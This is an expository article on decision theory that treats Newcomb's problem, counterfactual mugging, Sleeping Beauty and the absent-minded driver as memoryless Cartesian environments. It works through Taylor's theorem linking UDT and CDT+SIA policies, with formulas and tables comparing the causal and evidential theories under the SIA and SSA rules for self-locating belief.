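# Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and the absent-minded driver as memoryless Cartesian environments

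## Decision theories, self-locating belief and the memoryless environment

A memoryless Cartesian environment is a mathematical model of a decision problem in which an agent acts over several rounds and remembers nothing from one round to the next. In each round, the agent sees an observation and takes an action, and the world moves to a new state that depends partly on that action. Jessica Taylor proposed the model in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) and pointed out that several well-known puzzles of decision theory fit it. In the absent-minded driver, a driver passes two motorway exits and cannot tell at either one whether it is the first. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has already filled a box or left it empty, depending on what it expects the agent to choose. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor asks the agent for money if a coin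 lands one way. If the coin lands the other way, the predictor pays the agent a large prize, but only if it expects that the agent would have handed over the money when asked.

Of the three puzzles, only the absent-minded driver involves forgetting in the ordinary sense. Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging fit the model because Taylor supposes that the predictor runs a copy of the agent, a part of the world that follows the agent's policy. Neither the copy nor the original knows what the other did, so together they look like one agent who acts twice and forgets in between. The model is called "Cartesian" because it has a fixed boundary between agent and world, which only observations and actions cross.

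The theorem in Taylor's title connects choosing a policy in advance (UDT) with choosing an act by its causal effects (CDT), using a rule for beliefs about one's place in the world (SIA).

### Acts and policies

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. In the formula that Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives for it, each hypothesis $K$ describes one way in which the things the agent cares about might depend on what it does, and the value of an act $A$ is

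$$U(A)=\sum_K P(K)\,u(A,K).$$

The probabilities $P(K)$ stay the same whichever act is under consideration, so outcomes that an act merely indicates do not affect its evaluation. Evidential decision theory (EDT) replaces $P(K)$ with $P(K \mid A)$, the probability of $K$ given that the agent does $A$. Suppose a gene causes both an illness and a taste for liquorice, and liquorice itself is harmless. A CDT agent who likes liquorice eats it, but an EDT agent, at least on a simple reading of the theory, does not, because eating it would be evidence of having the gene.

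Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes updateless decision theory (UDT) from the position of a decision algorithm that receives an input (all its memories and sensory data) and must return an output. Any other program that runs the same algorithm on the same input will get the same output, so the choice determines what happens everywhere the algorithm runs on that input. Dai proposed choosing the output whose consequences across all those places are best in expectation, without explicitly updating probabilities on the input. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) describes a tidier version in which the algorithm, before receiving any input, calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and keeps the best one. When an input arrives, the algorithm returns the output that mapping prescribes. In Taylor's model the mapping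 is a policy, which gives the probability of each action for each observation. The ex ante optimal policy is the one with the highest expected utility as judged from the start, and a UDT agent follows that policy whatever it observes.

A CDT or EDT agent updates its beliefs on its observation before comparing the acts open to it, so it may act differently from the way it would have chosen beforehand. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives counterfactual mugging as an example: CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay when the predictor asks, though they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked before the coin toss. Philosophers disagree about how much this should count against the two theories. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004 that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads agents to disaster only when they cannot bind themselves in advance. Meacham (2009), in *Binding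 and Its Consequences*, works out what that defence would imply for other debates in decision theory and recommends rejecting it. Taylor's theorem is relevant to this dispute because it describes a class of problems in which a CDT agent that has not bound itself can still find no fault, when it acts, with the policy it would have chosen beforehand, provided it has suitable beliefs about where it is.

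Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that when one judges policies in advance by their causal effects, the verdict can depend on how far in advance one judges them. If a predictor used the agent's DNA at birth, for example, no commitment the agent made as an adult could affect the prediction. The paper therefore evaluates a policy evidentially, by what one should expect given that the agent has it. In Taylor's model the causal and evidential evaluations agree, because the process starts only once the policy is in place and every copy follows it.

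### Sleeping Beauty

An agent can know exactly what the world is like and still not know where in it she is. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which philosophers know from a 2000 paper by Adam Elga. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows this setup, but all the wakings look alike to her. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed tails?

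Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), Beauty's credence in being at a state is proportional to the expected number of instances there, where an instance is one occasion on which the agent or a copy consults the policy. The three possible states are Monday after heads, Monday after tails and Tuesday after tails. Each has an expected count of 1/2, so each gets credence 1/3 and tails gets 2/3, which is why SIA is also called generalised thirding. These credences match the frequencies, since over a hundred runs of the experiment Beauty wakes about 150 times, and about 100 of those wakings follow tails.

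Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she first weighs whole histories and only then divides each history's credence among the instances in it that share her present observation. She was certain on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so waking tells her nothing about the coin. Heads keeps its 1/2, and the two tails wakings get 1/4 each. Caspar Oesterheld wrote the rule out in a comment on Taylor's post. If the history $s_1 \dots s_n$ contains the observation $o$ in $\#(o)$ places, the credence in being at any one of those places is

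$$P(s_1 \dots s_n \mid o \text{ occurs at least once}) \cdot \frac{1}{\#(o)}.$$

This version of SSA is also called double halving, because Beauty's credence in tails is still 1/2 after someone tells her that it is Monday. Ordinary conditioning, starting from credences of 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for each of the two tails awakenings, would lower tails to 1/3. But "awake, and told that it is Monday" is a new observation that occurs exactly once in each history, so applying the rule to it gives tails 1/2 again.

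In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2017) describes the dispute between halfers and thirders as still open and examines whether decisions could settle it. Suppose that at every waking Beauty may accept a bet that wins her \$2 if the coin landed tails and costs her \$3 if it landed heads. On Sunday, she can calculate that always accepting wins \$4 after tails and loses \$3 after heads, for an average gain of 50 cents. On waking, a CDT agent assumes that her present choice doesn't affect the other waking, so she counts only \$2 in the tails case. An EDT agent takes accepting now as a sure sign that she accepts at the other waking too, so she counts \$4. The second bet in the table costs \$5 on heads, and on Sunday Beauty would want to reject it.

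| Value of accepting, compared with declining | Win \$2 on tails, lose \$3 on heads | Win \$2 on tails, lose \$5 on heads |
|---|---|---|
| Judged on Sunday, for every waking | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| CDT with SIA | +0.33 | −0.33 |
| CDT with SSA | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| EDT with SIA | +1.67 | +1.00 |
| EDT with SSA | +0.50 | −0.50 |

CDT with SSA leads Beauty to refuse the bet that she wanted on Sunday to take. EDT with SIA leads her to accept the one she wanted to refuse, because the second tails waking then counts twice, once in her credence and once in the stakes. The other two combinations, CDT with SIA and EDT with SSA, agree with her preferences on Sunday. Conitzer proves that under CDT, in additive games, where the payoffs from separate wakings add up, a thirder always maximises her ex ante expected payout and a halfer sometimes does not. He doubts that this settles what Beauty should believe,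 since in other games unintuitive actions can result for reasons unrelated to her beliefs. Abram Demski (2019), in *CDT=EDT=UDT*, concludes that the right way to form self-locating beliefs may depend on which decision theory one pairs them with.

### Taylor's definition

Taylor defines a memoryless Cartesian environment by eight parts:

1. the states that the world can be in;
2. the actions open to the agent;
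3. the observations that the agent can receive;
4. the one state in which the process starts, $s_0$;
5. a transition function, which gives the probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
6. an observation function, $m$, where $m(s)$ is what the agent sees in state $s$;
7. a set of end states, at which the process stops;
8. a utility function, $U$, which assigns a value to each end state.

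The agent has a policy $\pi$, where $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ when it sees observation $o$. In each round, the agent draws its action afresh from these probabilities. It therefore has the same action probabilities in any two states with the same observation, even if the states differ in other ways.

Taylor adds the assumption that the expected number of rounds is finite from any state and under any policy. This rules out, for example, a state in which the agent can wait and return to the same state. An agent that always waited would never reach an end state, so its policy would have no utility, and its expected number of visits to that state would be infinite. Cooper and colleagues start from an apparently weaker condition, that the process ends with probability 1 from every state and under every policy. They prove that this makes the expected length finite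 in their closely related setting.

Sleeping Beauty with the first bet is a small example. Utility depends only on the end state, which must therefore reflect Beauty's total winnings. Since she can't remember her Monday choice, the state of the environment must include it. After tails there must be two Tuesday states, one if she accepted on Monday and one if she declined. She makes the same observation, "awake", in both Tuesday states and both Monday states.

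Taylor's list has a single initial state and no separate chance events, and the agent acts in every state that is not an end state. The coin toss can therefore go into the transition out of a start state where, whatever the agent does, the next state is heads-Monday or tails-Monday with probability 1/2 each. It is best to give the start state its own observation. If it also had the observation "awake", Beauty would have to allow for being at the start, and SIA would give that a credence of 2/5 (one visit out of an expected two and a half). Her decision about the bet would be the same, since her action at the start has no effect, but her credences would differ from those in the original problem. Cooper and colleagues avoid the dummy state by starting from a probability distribution over states.

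### What the loss of memory changes

Most of this apparatus comes from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model in artificial intelligence. A POMDP also has states, actions, transition probabilities and observations that may not reveal the state. Its rewards usually arrive along the way rather than only at the end, but the more important difference here is that its agent may base an action on everything it has seen and done so far, while Taylor's agent has only the current observation. Demski notes that "memoryless POMDP" would be closer to the academic name for Taylor's environments. Taylor remarks that earlier work on memoryless POMDPs mostly concerned agents that have to learn how an unknown world behaves, whereas her agent knows the model from the outset. "Cartesian" does not by itself imply a lack of memory, since *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*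 uses it for a POMDP without rewards whose agent has internal states.

An agent without memory can do better by randomising. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) observe that a single agent with perfect recall never has a strict reason to randomise, and they give an example of a system that does. A developer installs a content recommender on many phones that cannot communicate during the day, and wants to find out what users like. If every phone follows the same deterministic rule, all the users see the same content and the developer learns very little. The developer learns more if each phone chooses content at random. In Taylor's terms, the phones are many instances with one observation, so a shared policy can make them behave differently only through chance.

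Forgetting can also make the decision theories recommend different choices. Commenting on IAFF-User-111 (2015), *Some work on connecting UDT and Reinforcement Learning*, Paul Christiano argued that EDT and CDT agents will choose alike if a policy matters only through the agent's actions and these affect the environment causally. UDT agents will make the same choices, because what one would do after observing X affects only what happens after observing X, so it makes no difference whether one updates first. He suggested that forgetfulness could break this agreement, since a forgetful agent's decision also bears on its beliefs about which state it is in now. He later accepted that the model under discussion could contain non-causal correlations of another kind. In a related result, Tewolde and colleagues prove that in problems where no history passes twice through situations the agent cannot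 tell apart, SIA and SSA yield the same credences, and CDT paired with SIA accepts the same policies as EDT paired with SSA.

### Values, visits and the causal test

Three quantities are enough to state Taylor's condition, and all of them depend on the policy $\pi$. The value $V_\pi(s)$ is the utility that the agent can expect once the process is at state $s$. At an end state it is simply $U(s)$. At any other state it is an average over the actions, weighted by the policy:

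$$V_\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a \mid m(s))\,Q_\pi(s,a).$$

Here $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected utility of taking action $a$ in state $s$ on this one occasion and following $\pi$ ever after, which is the expected value of the next state:

$$Q_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V_\pi(s').$$

The two definitions refer to each other, but the finiteness assumption guarantees that the recursion is well defined. The ex ante expected utility of a policy $\pi$ is $V_\pi(s_0)$, and a UDT agent looks for the policy that maximizes it.

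The third quantity, $F_\pi(s)$, is the expected number of times that the process visits $s$. It can exceed 1, since a state may recur. SIA then has a compact form. On seeing $o$, the agent's credence in being at a state $s$ that shows $o$ is

$$\frac{F_\pi(s)}{\sum_{s':\,m(s')=o} F_\pi(s')}.$$

A CDT agent at $o$ does not know which of these states it is in, and it takes its present act to have no influence on what it does in other rounds. So it averages $Q_\pi(s,a)$ over the states, using its credences as weights, and chooses an act for which the average is highest. The denominator is the same for every act and has no effect on the ranking. That leaves the causal test: for every observation $o$ and every act $a$ with $\pi(a \mid o)>0$,

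$$\sum_{s:\,m(s)=o} F_\pi(s)\,Q_\pi(s,a)\;=\;\max_{a'}\sum_{s:\,m(s)=o} F_\pi(s)\,Q_\pi(s,a').$$

A policy that passes the test is a CDT+SIA policy. Taylor deliberately omits the denominator because some observations may never occur under a given policy. For such an observation, the denominator would be zero and the credences undefined. Without the denominator, both sides of the test are zero, so the policy passes at that observation whatever it prescribes there.

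For Sleeping Beauty with the first bet, let $p$ be the probability that she accepts on waking.

| State | $F_\pi(s)$ | $Q_\pi(s,\text{accept})$ | $Q_\pi(s,\text{decline})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | $1/2$ | $-3$ | $0$ |
| Tails, Monday | $1/2$ | $2+2p$ | $2p$ |
| Tails, Tuesday, accepted on Monday | $p/2$ | $4$ | $2$ |
| Tails, Tuesday, declined on Monday | $(1-p)/2$ | $2$ | $0$ |

The $2p$ in the second row is what she expects to win on Tuesday, when she will again accept with probability $p$. Multiplying each visit count by its matching value and summing gives $0.5+2p$ for accepting and $2p$ for declining. Accepting is better by 0.5 whatever $p$ is, so the only CDT+SIA policy is to always accept. Dividing this 0.5 by the 1.5 expected wakings gives the 33 cents in the earlier table. The ex ante utility is $V_\pi(s_0)=p/2$, which is also highest at $p=1$.

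The agent's expectations about her own policy did not matter in this example, but in general they do, because both the visit counts and the values depend on what she does in the other rounds. The test therefore applies to a whole policy and does not generate an act directly. One supposes a policy, works out what an agent who expected to follow it would believe and prefer, and checks that she would not want to depart from it. Cooper and colleagues call such a policy ratifiable and compare it to an equilibrium in a game, where the players are the agent's own instances and each one's move is best given the moves of the rest.

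Taylor calls a policy that passes "locally optimal". She proves that every ex ante optimal policy is locally optimal, and notes that some locally optimal policies are not ex ante optimal. UDT in this form requires finding the best policy without specifying how, and she was partly motivated by the hope that a condition one can check observation by observation would lead to efficient algorithms in some cases. Tewolde and colleagues show that deciding whether any policy reaches a given ex ante utility is NP-hard, which means that an efficient general method very probably does not exist. The problem remains NP-hard even for game trees only three moves deep in which the agent can never tell one decision point from another.

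### The same idea as a game tree

Vladimir Slepnev had reached much the same model through game theory two years earlier, in February 2014. He was replying to Benja Fallenstein's *SUDT*, a simplified version of UDT in which one lists the possible worlds and the situations in which the agent might have to decide, then picks the policy with the highest expected utility over the worlds. Slepnev worried that such a list seems to put every coin toss before every action, which leaves no obvious room for a predictor who sees what the agent does and then decides whether to toss a coin.

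Slepnev's alternative was a game tree with one player. Play starts at the root and ends at a leaf, which has a utility. At a chance node, fixed probabilities determine the branch, and at a decision node, the player chooses it. Information sets group the decision nodes that the player cannot tell apart, and the player may have forgotten which sets she has already passed through. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had studied such problems in the 1997 paper that introduced the absent-minded driver. Slepnev added the idea of using the strategy with the highest expected utility from the root as a model of what a UDT agent does.

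The terms translate almost one-to-one into Taylor's. An information set corresponds to an observation, a leaf to an end state, and a chance node to a random transition. Sleeping Beauty's tree has a coin toss at the root, and all four of her waking states become decision nodes in one information set. The only real structural difference is that a tree has exactly one path to each node, while a state in Taylor's model may be reached by several paths, or more than once on the same path. One can always unroll the states into a tree by making a separate node for each path, though a state that can recur without limit produces an infinite tree.

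Slepnev also specified that his player makes an independent random choice at each node, which game theorists call a behavioural strategy. She may not pick a complete plan at random before the game and then stick to it. For Beauty, that would mean tossing a private coin on Sunday and obeying it at every waking, which she could do only if she remembered how it landed. Taylor's policies have the same restriction.

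Slepnev's version does not include credences about which node one is at. He counted this as an advantage, since the best strategy as judged from the root does not depend on such credences and a UDT agent can do without them. The causal test does need them, and Tewolde and colleagues supply them for game trees of the same kind. They define the visit frequency of an information set as the sum of the probabilities of reaching its nodes. Under SIA, the credence in a node is the probability of reaching it divided by that frequency. The expected utility of taking an action at a node and then following the strategy is Taylor's $Q$. Their condition for an equilibrium of CDT and SIA is then the causal test with the visit frequency left in as the denominator, and they apply it only at information sets that the player reaches with positive probability.

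## The absent-minded driver

The absent-minded driver is the simplest of Taylor's three puzzles because it has no predictor. LessWrong's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* notes that the driver's two choices are linked only because his memory is imperfect. Piccione and Rubinstein devised the problem in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) and found it paradoxical because it seemed to show that someone could make the best possible plan, learn nothing new and still have a reason to abandon it along the way.

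### The trip and the best plan

A man sits in a bar and plans his drive home. His home is off the second exit of the highway, and getting there has utility 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with utility 0. If he drives past both exits, he cannot turn back and must spend the night at a motel, with utility 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other.

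If he cannot randomise, he can either leave at every exit, which takes him to the disastrous area, or never leave, which takes him to the motel, so he should never leave. If he tosses a fair coin at each exit, he gets home a quarter of the time and reaches the motel a quarter of the time, for an expected utility of 1.25. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following a 1957 result by Isbell, that randomising at each decision is strictly better than every deterministic plan only in problems where a single path can pass through the same information set twice, a feature they call absentmindedness.

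Taylor's model needs two states for the exits, three end states and a single observation, "an exit". The process starts at the first exit. Since there is one observation and there are two actions, a policy is just a number $p$, the probability of continuing at an exit. At the second exit, the driver can expect $4(1-p)+p=4-3p$. At the first exit, he expects nothing if he leaves and $4-3p$ if he continues, so the ex ante expected utility is

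$$V_\pi(s_0)=p(4-3p)=4p-3p^2.$$

The slope of this curve is $4-6p$. It is zero at $p=2/3$, where the expected utility reaches its maximum of $4/3$, so the best plan is to continue with probability $2/3$.

The causal test uses the expected number of visits to each exit and the value of each act there.

| State | $F_\pi(s)$ | $Q_\pi(s,\text{continue})$ | $Q_\pi(s,\text{leave})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exit | $1$ | $4-3p$ | $0$ |
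| Second exit | $p$ | $1$ | $4$ |

When the exits are weighted by expected visits, continuing scores $(4-3p)+p=4-2p$ and leaving scores $4p$, so continuing has an advantage of $4-6p$. If $p<2/3$, continuing is better, so the driver passes the test only if he always continues, which contradicts $p<2/3$. If $p>2/3$, leaving is better, and he would have to leave every time, making $p=0$. The only value that passes is therefore $p=2/3$, where the two acts tie and the driver may randomise between them. His SIA credence in being at the first exit is then $1/(1+2/3)=3/5$, so leaving is worth $\tfrac25\cdot 4=8/5$ and continuing is worth $\tfrac35\cdot 2+\tfrac25\cdot 1=8/5$.

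The advantage of continuing, $4-6p$, is also the slope of the ex ante utility. The proof of Taylor's theorem depends on this equality.

### The claimed paradox

Piccione and Rubinstein begin with the driver who cannot randomise. He has planned never to leave, so when he reaches an exit he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now would give him $\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot 4=2$, while his plan gives him 1, so he now wants to leave, even though his tastes have not changed and he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit. But if this reasoning is sound, he would have followed it at the first exit too, and could never have reached the second. He must therefore be at the first exit, where he should continue, and the argument starts again.

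Allowing him to randomise does not remove the difficulty, at least on Piccione and Rubinstein's first analysis. Let $\alpha$ be the driver's credence that he is at the first exit. Suppose that he now reconsiders $p$, and that whatever he chooses will apply at this exit and at any later one. His expected utility is

$$\alpha(4p-3p^2)+(1-\alpha)(4-3p),$$

which is highest at $p=(7\alpha-3)/6\alpha$, or at 0 if that number is negative. A driver who planned on $2/3$ has $\alpha=3/5$, which makes $p=1/3$ the best choice. He expects $9/5$ from switching to $1/3$ and only $8/5$ from keeping to his plan. Yet as a plan made in the bar, $1/3$ has an expected utility of 1, no better than never leaving at all.

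This driver should also realise that he would have made the same switch at the other exit, in which case $3/5$ was the wrong credence. If he expects to continue with probability $q$, the credence should be $\alpha=1/(1+q)$ and his best choice is to continue with probability $p=(4-3q)/6$. His choice matches his expectation only if $p=q=4/9$. He then leaves with probability $5/9$, and the ex ante utility is $32/27$, or about 1.19. Piccione and Rubinstein's original paper correctly gives $5/9$ as the probability of leaving, but one passage of their later reply gives it as the probability of continuing.

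The original plan survives this kind of reconsideration only if $\alpha=1$. Joseph Halpern, one of several game theorists who responded to the puzzle in 1997, in effect proposed this value by supposing that a driver who reviews his strategy believes he is at the first exit. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) found this hard to justify. A driver who wants to change the plan might infer that he has not had the opportunity before. But then he should also draw inferences from his willingness to keep the plan, and if he keeps it, he cannot rule out being at the second exit.

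### Which acts are up for choice

The reply closest to Taylor's theorem came from Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, who agreed that the considerations at an exit differ from those in the bar but denied that there was any inconsistency. In their view, a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there. He knows that the same reasoning would lead him to the same conclusion at the other exit, but his present decision does not control what he does at a place where he isn't. So his choice now and his expected conduct at the other exit need separate symbols. If he continues now with probability $p$ and expects to continue at the other exit with probability $q$, he has

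$$\frac{1}{1+q}\Big(4p(1-q)+pq\Big)+\frac{q}{1+q}\Big(4-3p\Big)=\frac{4p+4q-6pq}{1+q}.$$

For a given $q$, the effect of raising $p$ has the sign of $4-6q$. The driver's best reply is therefore to continue for certain if $q$ is below $2/3$ and to leave for certain if it is above. At $q=2/3$ every $p$ is equally good, including $2/3$ itself, so this is the only value of $q$ at which doing what he expects to do is a best reply. This condition is Taylor's causal test in different notation.

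Piccione and Rubinstein had already considered this solution, which they called the modified multiself approach. In this approach, the driver assumes that his "twin-self" will follow the plan at the other exit whatever he does now. They did the calculation with $3/5$ and $8/5$ given above, proved that an optimal strategy always passes the corresponding test in finite decision problems, and thanked Aumann for his help with that part of the paper. But they disputed his group's claim that this was the only correct way to see the problem.

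Aumann and colleagues had thought it mysterious that a driver should suppose his choice at one exit to control his choice at another. Piccione and Rubinstein's main objection was that it is no less mysterious for a driver to depart from his plan and treat the departure as an isolated event, which is no evidence of what he would do later in identical circumstances. This is very close to the usual dispute between CDT and EDT, although neither side described it that way. Schwarz (2015) notes in *Lost memories and useless coins* that Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation implicitly takes the evidential side, because it lets the probability of continuing at the other exit vary with the present choice. But it keeps the driver's credence about where he is fixed at $3/5$, although that credence should vary with the choice for the same reason. An evidential driver would let both vary and a causal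 driver would hold both fixed, so neither theory supports the answers $1/3$ and $4/9$, which come from varying one and fixing the other.

Piccione and Rubinstein's reply to their critics also contains a new test. Suppose a program works out the rational strategy at each exit. The driver may then type Y to carry it out, or N to erase the program and install another that continues with some fixed probability $p^*$ at this exit and any later one. Piccione and Rubinstein say that, intuitively, a driver with a rational program should type Y whatever $p^*$ is. But if the program recommends continuing with probability $2/3$ and $p^*=1/3$, typing N has an expected payoff of $9/5$, compared with $8/5$ for typing Y. Only the program that continues with probability $4/9$ passes the test for every $p^*$.

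A CDT agent need not be embarrassed by this, because the offer changes the problem. Typing N now really does cause different behaviour at the next exit, so the causal test should count that effect. The original plan is also no longer the best one available in the bar. Suppose the driver types N with probability $r$ at each exit where he is asked, and otherwise continues with probability $2/3$. With $p^*=1/3$, typing N is worth 1 at the first exit and 3 at the second, where typing Y is worth 2. His ex ante utility is

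$$r+(1-r)\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\big(3r+2(1-r)\big)=\tfrac43+\tfrac13 r-\tfrac23 r^2.$$

This reaches its maximum of 1.375 at $r=1/4$, so he does better if he sometimes types N. Being able to replace the program gives him a small substitute for memory, because what happens at the second exit can now depend on what he typed at the first. His temptation to type N agrees with what he would have wanted in the bar.

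Two of Piccione and Rubinstein's other points are harder to dismiss. One concerns a driver who cannot randomise, a case Aumann and colleagues considered less interesting. His best plan is never to leave, but no policy open to him passes the causal test, because if he always continues he would rather leave, and if he always leaves he would rather continue. Taylor's theorem does not cover him because it assumes that the agent can choose any probabilities. Piccione and Rubinstein replied that rationality concerns choice from a given set of alternatives, which need not include randomising.

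They also objected to treating the driver as more than one person. Itzhak Gilboa had modelled him as two independent agents, each equally likely to be at the first exit. In the only symmetric equilibrium of this game, both agents continue with probability $2/3$. The game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always continues and the other always exits. With probability $1/2$, the agent who continues comes first and the other then takes the road home, so the expected utility is 2, more than any plan can achieve in the original problem. This equilibrium cannot arise in Taylor's model because the instances share one policy.

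Piccione and Rubinstein did not doubt that committing to $2/3$ in advance was right. In the LessWrong post *The absent-minded driver*, Wei Dai asks why anyone should want more than that. The driver could remember the plan, or work it out again at each exit, and follow it without estimating where he is. Dai observes that Aumann and colleagues never argue against this simpler approach, and suspects that they preferred their own partly because the probability of being at the first exit seems as though it should matter. UDT does not use that probability, and in the driver's case it does no worse without it. The causal analysis adds an explanation of why a driver who thinks about where he is and compares the effects of his acts still has no reason to depart from the plan.

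### Four pairings on one road

The absent-minded driver is useful for comparing CDT and EDT under the two rules for self-locating belief, because the driver's policy affects how many exits he passes. Under CDT with SIA, he calculates the causal effect of his choice at the current exit and finds that he should continue with probability $2/3$.

EDT with SSA gives the same number. In a comment on *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, Oesterheld writes out a general formula for this pairing, after noting that the philosopher Rachael Briggs had already shown both pairings to agree with the ex ante optimum in some class of cases. The agent supposes that it adopts a certain act at the present observation, wherever that observation occurs, and averages utility over whole histories and its possible places in them. There are three histories here. The driver leaves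 at once with probability $1-p$, passing one exit. He continues and then leaves with probability $p(1-p)$, or continues twice with probability $p^2$, and either way he passes two exits. SSA divides the probability of each of these longer histories equally between its two exits, so the expected utility is

$$(1-p)\cdot 0+2\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{2}\cdot 4+2\cdot\frac{p^2}{2}\cdot 1=4p-3p^2.$$

The division into exits cancels out and leaves the ex ante utility, with its maximum at $2/3$.

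EDT with SIA uses the credences $1/(1+p)$ and $p/(1+p)$ and lets them vary with $p$:

$$\frac{1}{1+p}(4p-3p^2)+\frac{p}{1+p}(4-3p)=\frac{8p-6p^2}{1+p}.$$

This is highest at $p=\sqrt{7/3}-1$, or about 0.53. To see why this is the wrong answer, suppose someone records the final utility of each trip once for every exit the driver reaches. The formula gives the average entry in this record. A trip that ends at home or at the motel appears twice, and a trip to the disastrous area appears once. Lowering $p$ from $2/3$ reduces the average utility of a trip, but it also reduces the average number of exits reached per trip, and the average entry rises until $p$ is about 0.53. One commenter on Dai's post derives the same formula and says it is correct for pricing bets offered separately at each exit, but should not be maximised to choose $p$.

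CDT with SSA errs in the other direction. If the driver expects to continue with probability $p$, his credence is $1-p/2$ for the first exit and $p/2$ for the second. Continuing gains $4-3p$ at the first exit and loses 3 at the second, so its advantage is

$$\Big(1-\frac p2\Big)(4-3p)-\frac p2\cdot 3=4-\frac{13}{2}p+\frac32p^2.$$

Under SSA, the driver's expected gain from continuing instead of exiting is zero when he continues with probability $p=(13-\sqrt{73})/6$, or about 0.74. At the optimal $p=2/3$, his credence that he is at the first exit is $2/3$ under SSA, but would be $3/5$ under SIA. Continuing is the right act at the first exit, and the extra credence is enough to make him prefer it.

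| Way of reasoning | Probability of continuing | Utility expected at an exit | Ex ante utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | 0.667 | 1.600 | 1.333 |
| EDT with SSA | 0.667 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| CDT with SSA | 0.743 | 1.485 | 1.316 |
| EDT with SIA | 0.528 | 1.670 | 1.275 |
| Location held fixed, later acts re-chosen | 0.444 | 1.641 | 1.185 |

The losses are small with these payoffs, but they would recur on every trip. For CDT with SSA and EDT with SIA, the loss comes entirely from the varying number of exits the driver reaches. *The absent-minded variations*, another LessWrong post, adds a third decision point that the driver reaches if he leaves at the first exit, and where both of his acts are worth 0. The new decision does not affect the payoff, but it ensures that every trip includes exactly two decisions. SIA and SSA then both give credence $1/2$ to the first exit, $p/2$ to the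 second and $(1-p)/2$ to the new point. Under CDT, the advantage of continuing is half of $4-6p$. Under EDT, the expected utility is $4p-3p^2$. All four pairings therefore recommend $2/3$. The reasoning in the table's last row still gives $4/9$, because the mistake there is re-choosing the later act while holding the driver's location fixed.

### Schwarz's case for halving

Despite the agreement on $2/3$ in the table, a driver who follows CDT with SIA changes his valuation along the way. He expects $4/3$ in the bar and $8/5$ as soon as he reaches an exit, although he always knew he would reach one. In the draft *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) treats this jump as part of the paradox and attributes it to thirding. A halfer who follows EDT expects $4p-3p^2$ for every $p$, both in the bar and on the road, so his choice and his valuation stay the same. Schwarz concludes that halfers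 face no paradox.

Schwarz suggests that someone could exploit a thirder's change of valuation for a guaranteed profit, by buying a fair coin from the driver in the bar and selling it back on the road. In the bar, the coin is worth $5/4$ to the driver. At an exit, tossing it is worth $(2+q)/(1+q)$ according to the causal formula, which is always at least $3/2$.

The profit depends on how often the seller makes the offer. Suppose that the driver follows the $2/3$ plan, has sold the right to his trip's utility for a little over $4/3$, and can buy such a claim at an exit for a little under $8/5$. If the seller appears only at the first exit, and the driver knows this, he can infer from the offer that he is there, and he values the claim at $4/3$ again. If the seller appears at every exit, the driver may buy two claims on one trip. He reaches an average of $5/3$ exits per trip, and if he buys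 a claim at each, the claims pay an average of $4/3$ from the first exit plus $\tfrac23\cdot 2$ from the second, or $8/3$ in all. This averages $8/5$ per claim, so $8/5$ is the right valuation when the offer is repeated at every exit.

*The Forgetful Passenger*, a second note by Aumann and colleagues, makes the point with a lottery. A forgetful passenger can buy a \$30 ticket at each of two intersections. The car has an even chance of turning off at each one, and every ticket wins \$100 if the car passes both. A ticket has a 1/4 chance of winning at the start, which makes it a bad buy, and a 1/2 chance at the second intersection, which makes it a good one. Buying at every intersection gains the passenger \$5 per trip on average, so the passenger should refuse a single ticket at the start but accept one whenever it is offered on the road. Aumann and colleagues distinguish this from the driver's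 problem, because the value of a bet can change without changing which plan is best. In *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, Rabinowicz (2003) likewise accepts that the driver's evaluation of his strategy changes over time, but considers the danger that he will abandon it only apparent.

Halving can also lose money when it is paired with CDT rather than EDT, as it did in Sleeping Beauty's bets. In a problem of the same form, Piccione and Rubinstein offer a halfer a bet at every decision that wins \$1.10 if chance has led to only one decision and loses \$1 if it has led to two. A halfer who follows CDT accepts every time and loses 45 cents on average. The absent-minded driver therefore supports halving only in combination with EDT, or with a version of CDT that gives the same results.

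Schwarz prefers the second option, but admits that the reasoning is incomplete. If the driver chooses a coin now, he is certain that he uses the same coin at any exit he reaches. Schwarz argues that "any exit" includes this one, so the bias of the coin used "at any exit" causally depends on the present choice, and a CDT agent should not hold it fixed. This recovers $4p-3p^2$ by letting the choice at the other exit change with the present one. Aumann and colleagues reject that step, and most causal decision theorists would regard it as evidential.

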